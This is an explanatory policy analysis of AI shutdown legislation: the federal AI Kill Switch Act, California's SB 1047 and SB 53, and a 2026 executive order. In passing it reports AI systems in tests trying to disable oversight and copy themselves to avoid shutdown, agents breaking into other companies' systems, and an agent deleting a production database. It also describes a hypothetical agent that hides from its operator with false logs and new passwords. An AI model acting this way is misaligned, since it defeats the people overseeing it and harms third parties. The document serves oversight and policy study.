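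Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute stressed national security, and said that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a great step but said that more work was needed to address the risk of human extinction.

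The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. A similar share, 83%, supported an off-switch in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Neither figure measures how many voters would trust a member of the president's cabinet to decide when to shut a system down.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If one chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the speed used earlier to illustrate Sanders and Casar's bill, that is about 7 × 10^25 calculations, seven times the threshold in their bill. Because the limit is in dollars, a developer can do twice as much computing before reaching it if the hourly price of chips halves.

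The company must also run the system or a product that contains it, offer the system to others through a hosted service or a similar connection, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue test will probably limit the bill mainly to major AI developers and system builders. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt, and Lieu has said that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models.

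The phrase "gross revenue from such technology" could refer to revenue from each model separately or from all of a company's large models combined. If the test applies to each model, the developer of a model released in February 2027 would have no duties for it until 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. By then, a newer model may well have replaced it. If the test combines revenue from all large models, as the sponsors presumably intended, OpenAI would qualify from the first day.

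The Secretary could settle the matter, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department must consider the burden on small businesses, national security, what the systems can do and how companies make the weights available. These updates let the law keep up with the technology and let officials widen or narrow the group of companies they can give orders to, without another vote in Congress.

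### What the companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

Beyond an ordinary off-switch, the company must be able to suspend the account of any user whom it or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Under the bill, the government could order a suspension only after an incident, but a customer suspended this way would have no right of appeal.

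The bill also lists gentler measures. A company could slow a model down, give it fewer chips, disable one of its abilities, or move the customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If an agent started to misuse its web browser, for example, its developer could remove the browser and let the model keep answering questions.

Lieu describes the response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will work, although the bill's text is weaker. The Secretary must "consider" requiring graduated measures and the risk that they would disrupt critical infrastructure, but could decide not to require them. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company could cite that requirement in court, but it doesn't oblige the government to choose the mildest measure that would work.

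The bill does not require companies to test their kill switches, so a switch might first be tested in an emergency. CISA could perhaps require drills in its rules. It must also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, which are due within 180 days, three months after the binding rules.

A clause on compliance makes this worse by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company that received a shutdown order and found that its off-switch did not work would have 30 days to repair the switch without paying a penalty. The sponsors can hardly have meant this, and a short amendment could exclude emergency orders from the clause.

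### The four kinds of incident

The bill defines four "covered incidents", which a company must report to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of them:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
3. concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
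4. loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of loss of control include a system that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind has a threshold of harm, so the government need not wait for deaths before acting on the first. If a model hides from its monitors, the government already has grounds for an order, even if the model has not hurt anybody. The second kind is still necessary for plain mistakes. A faulty model that gives hospitals wrong drug doses may kill people without pursuing any goal of its own or hiding anything.

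However, the third and fourth kinds could cover very small events. Lieu's article describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, apparently while trying to fix a mismatch in its login details. A lawyer could argue that the agent pursued an unintended goal, or that it pursued the intended one badly. An agent that leaves a failed step out of its log has arguably concealed an action. The department might receive thousands of reports about trivial matters if companies read the definitions literally, but it might miss the early signs that the definitions are meant to catch if companies read them narrowly.

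The reports would improve transparency towards the government but do little for the public. The bill exempts the nonpublic information in them from freedom-of-information laws. When the Secretary issues an order, Congress must receive a report on the incident, the company and each measure, but the bill does not require anyone to publish that report.

### From the order to the court

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a covered incident has occurred. No judge has to approve the order. The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model weights and its technical records, warn users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or an examination of the records. Preserving the weights retains evidence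 and allows the company to restart the model later.

Suppose that at nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027 the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model, and the company obeys at once.

| Time | What happens | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | The Secretary issues the order | Off |
| Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m. | The company's 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider run out | Off, because a petition does not suspend the order |
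| Monday 8 March, 9 a.m. | The Secretary's five days to answer a last-minute petition run out; silence counts as refusal | Off, unless the Secretary has relented |
| Friday 30 April | The 60 days for a petition to the federal appeals court in Washington run out | Off, unless the Secretary or the court has intervened |

The company does not have to wait until April to go to court. The bill does not require it to ask the Secretary first, so its lawyers could file a petition on Monday afternoon and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case. However, the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

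The bill also does not set a date on which an order expires, or a test that a repaired model must pass before it can return. The Universal Guidelines of 2018 had the same gap, but it matters more in a law. A company could lose many of its customers during a few weeks offline because of a mistaken order. When the order is justified, the company needs to know what evidence of safety would be enough. A hospital that relies on the model has even less protection, because only the company can petition.

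### The price of refusing

A company that disobeys an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as having no off-switch, would cost up to $2 million a day. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The larger penalty is about 18% of that daily figure, and the smaller one is less than 2%.

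If a single model brought in more than $20 million a day, the penalty for disobeying would be less than the revenue lost by switching it off. A company would still have other reasons to comply. The Secretary can ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who defied a judge's order would risk much more than a fine. Customers might also leave a developer that kept a dangerous model running. But the Secretary can impose the penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the company would face only the threat of a penalty during the first days of an emergency.

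The same sum would be ruinous for a smaller company. A developer that just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times that amount. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would put similar pressure on both companies.

### Whether the bill would have covered the two events

As worded, the bill may not have applied to either of the summer's events, although according to the press release it addresses the problems caused by both.

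Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not cover the Hugging Face incident. First, a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the break-in occurred during an internal evaluation. Second, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

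A government lawyer could answer both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that is inside another company's computers has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test continued until its staff ended it. On the unreleased model, the lawyer could argue that the bill covers all the large models of any company that qualifies, and OpenAI sells others. A court would have to choose between these readings, probably long after the emergency.

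The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This probably explains the poor fit, since the sponsors drafted the exclusion before they knew the details of the case they later used to promote the bill.

Excluding testing makes sense, because developers would be less willing to look for bad behaviour if they had to report everything they provoked on purpose. But the exclusion could be limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Developers could then still test freely, and a break-in at another company would count as an incident. This change has become more necessary since July, because the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later also began in cybersecurity tests.

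The case behind the export-control order meets the bill's criteria even less well. In June the government feared what attackers might do with Fable 5, but the model had not escaped anyone's control, and nobody reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers had been probing the safeguards, which is a kind of testing. The Secretary would therefore probably have had no grounds for an order under the bill.

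The bill lets the government give orders only once an incident has occurred. Carson praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on the measures that companies should be able to take. The bill also does not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so a company could receive another letter like the one of 12 June even after Congress had created a proper procedure.

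### Where somebody can stop an AI system

The bill gives the off-switch to the company that offers the model, but other people have switches too. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes several levels of intervention, from hardware to software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" who have technical control and may not be the developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad, and broader ones do more collateral damage.

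| Level | Who usually controls it | A narrow intervention | A broad one, and whom else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or the business that sells the service | Suspend one customer | Suspend a whole class of customers, most of them innocent |
| Access to the model | The developer | Block one program from using the model | Withdraw the model from everybody, including people who use it to defend networks |
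| Network | Internet providers, exchanges and cloud companies | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site, with every other service it hosts |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the electricity company | Disconnect one customer's machines | Cut the power to all customers in the building |
| Chip | The operator of the hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands, and stop any unrelated work running on them |

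The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block his account or internet address without affecting other users. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several interventions by companies that have never worked together. Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that it worked. Officials would have few of these answers in the first hour unless somebody had already prepared a list.

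*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case in which the obvious kill switches fail. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new passwords for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. The developer has no operational control over the adapted agent, and the firm cannot cancel passwords it does not know about.

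Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary might have no authority over anyone able to stop the agent. The mid-sized firm would be far below the revenue threshold, the developer would be covered but unable to stop the agent, and the owner of the building would not be covered merely for renting out space. CISA might close part of this gap by requiring developers to keep a remote off-switch for every copy they license. Some business customers would object because a supplier could then stop software running on their own machines.

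Cutting the power is a poor substitute. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup power could also keep the agent running, as it kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This is a little harsh on Lieu and Moran's bill, which at least makes developers prepare a switch in advance, but it is fair about everything below the level of the model.

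In Hall's *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cutoff "technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. He considers a global shutdown almost impossible, but thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the switch into the chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Operators would not have to find a rogue system before stopping it. But anyone who blocked the messages could halt every hospital, bank and laboratory that used the chips.

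Vermeer adds that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because stopping a product costs them money and helps their competitors. This is probably the best argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a shutdown.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

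The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who may be the wrong person to make it. Presidents choose their secretaries and can dismiss them, and the events of June show why a company might doubt a secretary's impartiality. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The order may have been justified, but Anthropic had some reason to suspect that officials held a grudge against it.

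Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a government power to block dangerous models. He wanted officials to rely on a third party's assessment, and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The bill provides for consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and an appeal to the courts. But the two officials work for the same president, and the bill does not require an independent expert to confirm that an incident took place.

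Lieu replies that the government is already shutting models down under a trade law not designed for the purpose, and that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". This is a strong argument for having some procedure, but it does not show that the Secretary should be able to keep a model offline indefinitely. It might be better to let the Secretary act alone at first, but have the order lapse after a few days unless a judge, advised by independent experts, has confirmed it. The government could still act quickly, but it would have to go to court instead of leaving that to the company.

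Foreign customers also worry that a decision in Washington can take away a service they depend on. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report, published the day before the bill was introduced, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". The bill would put that term into law, and it does not require the Secretary to consult or warn any allied government.

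The bill does not define "shut down", so an order could require a company only to withdraw a public service, or also to stop using the model internally. The bill does not mention training.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the very idea of a kill switch in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They imagine a rogue system that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out its operators. They think such scenarios make good science fiction but bad policy. Their example is a sound objection to a switch that depends on the same servers and passwords as the model, but an engineer could build a separate control that the model cannot reach. That control would need protection too, because a hacker who took it over could switch off a service that banks and hospitals use. The bill sets no security standard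 for the switch.

Lieu compares the shutdown power with product recalls. Federal agencies can order recalls of contaminated food and cars with serious defects, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. The comparison supports government intervention in general, but a car recall does not stop cars while people are driving them. A closer equivalent would be an order to move customers to an earlier version of the model, which the bill lists among its gentler measures. An immediate stop is easier to justify when a system is still doing damage, as a machine on a factory floor might be.

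Free-market critics think the bill would do more harm than good. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, argues in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the bill would give the government sweeping power and seriously harm competition and security. Rep. Ted Lieu, in an interview quoted in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), answered that the bill does not slow companies down in building their models and compared it with crash tests for cars.

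He is mostly right about the cost of the switch itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop it, and the revenue test spares small developers. The comparison with crash tests is less apt, because carmakers do those tests before selling cars and this bill requires no test before release. A mistaken order would do more damage than the cost of the switch, and it would hurt customers as well as the company. The June episode, when defenders lost their tools along with everyone else, also gives some support to Ibrahim's point about security.

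### The bill in December 2026

In early December the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had said on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. If it doesn't pass by then, the bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. Lieu will be in a better position to do that, because House Democrats are about to control the chamber and on 18 November elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

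Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. The bill would set minimum federal standards that states could strengthen. If it required developers to test their off-switches, it would fill one of the larger gaps in the Kill Switch Act.

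Several other federal proposals compete for the same attention, apart from Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence:

- The AI Emergency Button Act is a rival kill-switch bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy, who asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026); one senator can block such a request, and Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reports that Kennedy's fellow Republican did so on 16 September.
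- Senator Josh Hawley has an AI safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found in September that senators expected no movement on it.
- Moran introduced a bill in June to create a federal system for reporting AI incidents.
- The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.
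- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's December article "The strongest AI bills yet".
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer describes in the same article, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways they did not intend.

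## California's shutdown and transparency rules

California has already had much of the debate now under way in Congress. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill passed by the legislature that required an off-switch. A year later he signed a law that requires disclosure but not an off-switch, and in September 2026 he asked his officials how the state could require one. His choices matter well beyond the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

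### SB 1047 and the duty to have a switch

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. The sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

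The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier to illustrate the federal bills, that many calculations cost about $139 million, so a model that met one test would usually have met the other. Cheaper chips would have left more powerful models outside the bill, as with the federal bill's dollar limit.

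Before training such a model, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. This went further than Lieu and Moran's federal bill, which does not mention training.

The developer would have had to decide and write down in advance the conditions under which it would shut the model down, taking into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

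### Copies that nobody can recall

The bill was limited to models that the developer controls because people can download open-weight models, adapt them and pass them on. A copy runs without any contact with the developer, so the developer can't cut it off remotely. The developer usually doesn't know how many copies exist or where they are.

A shutdown routine built into the software that comes with the model would not help much, because anyone able to run the model could delete the routine or load the weights into different software. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is not a reliable substitute. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit, undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

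Wiener's original text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in "a person's" custody or control. Open-source developers feared that this made them responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers. If it did, nobody could have lawfully published the weights of a covered model. Wiener then narrowed the duty to what the developer itself controlled, so Meta, for example, could have complied by being able to stop the copies on its own servers.

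The amended bill dealt with other people's copies by restricting release, while the developer still had control. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of a covered model became the developer of a new one, with their own duty to have an off-switch. If they spent less, the adapted model still counted as a derivative of the original.

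This left some modified models without a required shutdown switch. Suppose a firm spends $2 million turning an open-weight model into a tool for breaking into networks, then loses control of it. The firm spent too little to be required to build a switch. The original developer might be sued over whether it took enough care before release, but it has no way to stop the tool. SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, but running a finished model takes far less capacity.

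Later shutdown proposals have not solved this problem. A government can delay a release or require cloud companies to disconnect a customer, but it would have to find a model running on somebody's own hardware before it could act. Supporters of open-weight models would call this independence an advantage. When the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, customers lost access within hours, whereas a hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept its access.

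### Opposition, amendments and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow progress and drive companies out of California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but other prominent researchers did not. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology.

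His Stanford colleague Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the kill switch would discourage people from building on open-weight models, for fear that the models might disappear. Wiener had already narrowed the shutdown duty, so this objection no longer applied to the bill's text. Li's objection to the bill as a whole was stronger. A company that may have to answer for strangers' cheap adaptations of its models could stop publishing weights, and university laboratories that cannot afford to train large models depend on those weights.

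Wiener made further concessions in August, several of them at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill kept the shutdown duty. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed it at the end of the month.

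Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it too stringent, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, but his veto message did not object to the off-switch. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards even to basic uses of a large model.

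His point about small models is fair, but it justifies covering more models rather than leaving the large ones without rules. His next frontier AI law also used a threshold of 10^26 calculations.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Li, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), warned of severe harms but did not recommend a kill switch. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their work. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), critics of AI safety laws still argued that early safeguards could stifle innovation and that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. Requiring disclosure was a clever answer to the objection about evidence, because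 it produces some of what the critics found lacking.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under *SB 53*, these companies must write, implement and publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's risk thresholds and safeguards, the security of its model weights, and its response to safety incidents. Many developers had already published such documents voluntarily,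 but a company that breaks its framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses, the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of information it removed. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models that only its own staff use, normally every three months.

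Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the same office:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

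The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The law also bars developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee every month what they have done in response. However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

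### The first year of disclosure

The Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, so it is too early to judge the law by its statistics. The law has already had some influence. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The title describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and the state checks their claims. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

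The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 exposed a weakness in the definition of an incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody reported a death or an injury, so the clause on loss of control would not have applied. California might have argued that the models had deceived OpenAI, but it would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of agents that go on to attack another company, and still reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

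An early dispute showed how difficult it is to enforce a framework that a company wrote for itself. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. When a law holds companies to their own frameworks, a company that drafts vaguely has more room to defend itself.

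Critics also complain that companies vouch for their own safety. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to use any. Evaluators who are involved may get little information. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, TechRepublic reported. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January 2027, has said that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026)).

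The criticism is a little too broad, because SB 53 also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can honestly publish a weak framework, follow it fully and still comply with the law.

### The executive order of September 2026

Newsom took up the idea of a kill switch again on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after the break-ins.

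The order did not require anyone to build a switch. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

1. Large developers would have independent testers on site to carry out regular audits and evaluations.
2. Independent testers would verify the safety documents that companies must already file.
3. Frontier models would have a "kill switch", and independent testers would verify "on an ongoing basis" that it worked.
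4. Companies would have to report a wider range of incidents involving loss of control.

The third item corrects a serious omission in the federal bill, which does not require companies to test their switches.

"Independent verification organisations" would do the testing. Earlier that month Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify these organisations, and a separate law that regulates AI auditors. His order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria, so even if the legislature made verification compulsory in January, no certified testers would be available for several months.

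Newsom appointed four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former executive at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

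### How the proposed shutdown would work

The report divides the work of stopping a model between the company and the state. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a company would have to develop a protocol for containing risks and shutting its models down, and an independent party would verify it. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency.

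The company would then have the first chance to act in an incident. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the report describes several layers of intervention, although the term "kill switch" suggests a simple on-off switch. A developer might, for example, cancel an agent's passwords before withdrawing the whole model. If the company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, the state could order an immediate shutdown, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

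Making the order depend on a refusal is a sensible safeguard against political abuse, and the federal bill lacks it. An official with a grudge could not begin by switching off a company's product, because the company could avoid the order by dealing with the problem. But the legislature would have to define refusal. A company that spends six hours investigating has not refused, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The legislature could set a short deadline, after which silence or delay would count as a refusal.

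An order to the company also doesn't stop copies on machines the company doesn't control. To stop those, the state would need authority over whoever runs the machines.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, had expected the section on the kill switch to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by what it said about emergency powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* is more critical, warning that undefined triggers and untested controls could undermine both the Californian and the federal proposals. Feldgoise and colleagues note that industrial plants have systems that halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. At a refinery, an engineer can set such a system to act at a particular pressure. No equivalent gauge exists for a model that is starting to escape control, so some human judgement is unavoidable. The criticism about untested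 controls applies much less to California, because the report calls for developers to demonstrate their switches.

### Standards, testers and limits on self-improvement

The other recommendations would provide much of the information needed to order a shutdown. They would cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. The shorter deadline would help only with incidents that companies notice. Newsom's order mentions agents that hacked other companies undetected for months. If the deadline runs from discovery, as it does under SB 53, a company with poor monitoring could meet it and still report far too late.

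The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company writes the standard and hires its own auditor. California would license the testers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they get more work. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Bullock noted that it leaves the legislature to make the final decision on who selects and pays them. That decision may matter as much as the standards, because a tester that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to overlook problems.

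The report proposes that a company that invests heavily in AI research should count as a large frontier developer even if it sells very little. This would close a gap created by SB 53's revenue threshold. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion without a product on sale, so it could have trained a dangerous model and remained below the threshold. The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

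The most far-reaching proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

A cap would be hard to define. If 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips run agents that design new models, the company might report 5%. It would report less if it classified some of those agents as ordinary programming assistants. A few very capable agents could also speed up research more than many weak ones. The duty to disclose is useful even if no cap follows, because the public has little idea how much of this work companies have automated.

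### Disclosure compared with shutdown

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop a model | The developer; operators of large clusters for some customers | Nobody | Developers of large systems |
| Who may order a shutdown | A court, at the attorney general's request | Nobody | The state |
| Trigger | Conditions that the developer wrote in advance | None | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
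| Outside checks | Annual audit | Published documents and incident reports | Licensed testers |

Disclosure is most useful before an emergency, when a buyer can compare two developers' risk assessments and a legislator can see which dangers companies already take seriously. It also helps with open-weight models, because a warning published at release can reach people whose copies nobody can recall. But if an agent were copying customer data from a dozen banks, SB 53 would not require its developer to stop it, unless perhaps the developer's own framework called for it.

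A shutdown power can stop harm that is already under way, but not gradual harm that nobody has recognised. Officials who had never seen a company's test results would also struggle to judge whether its explanation for a strange incident was true. SB 1047 required developers to publish a safety protocol as well as have a switch. By dropping the switch, Newsom got a law that far fewer companies opposed and that Anthropic endorsed before he signed it, but this left the state without an emergency power when the break-ins began.

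### Whether a state should hold this power

Safety groups welcomed the report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, said it took the challenge seriously. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature. The governor's office selected these comments, so they don't show how many groups had doubts.

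Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Before joining Anthropic, Cuéllar helped lead the state's 2025 expert report and worked on *Trust but Verify*. Such moves are hard to avoid because few people have this expertise, but they make strict rules on auditors' independence more important.

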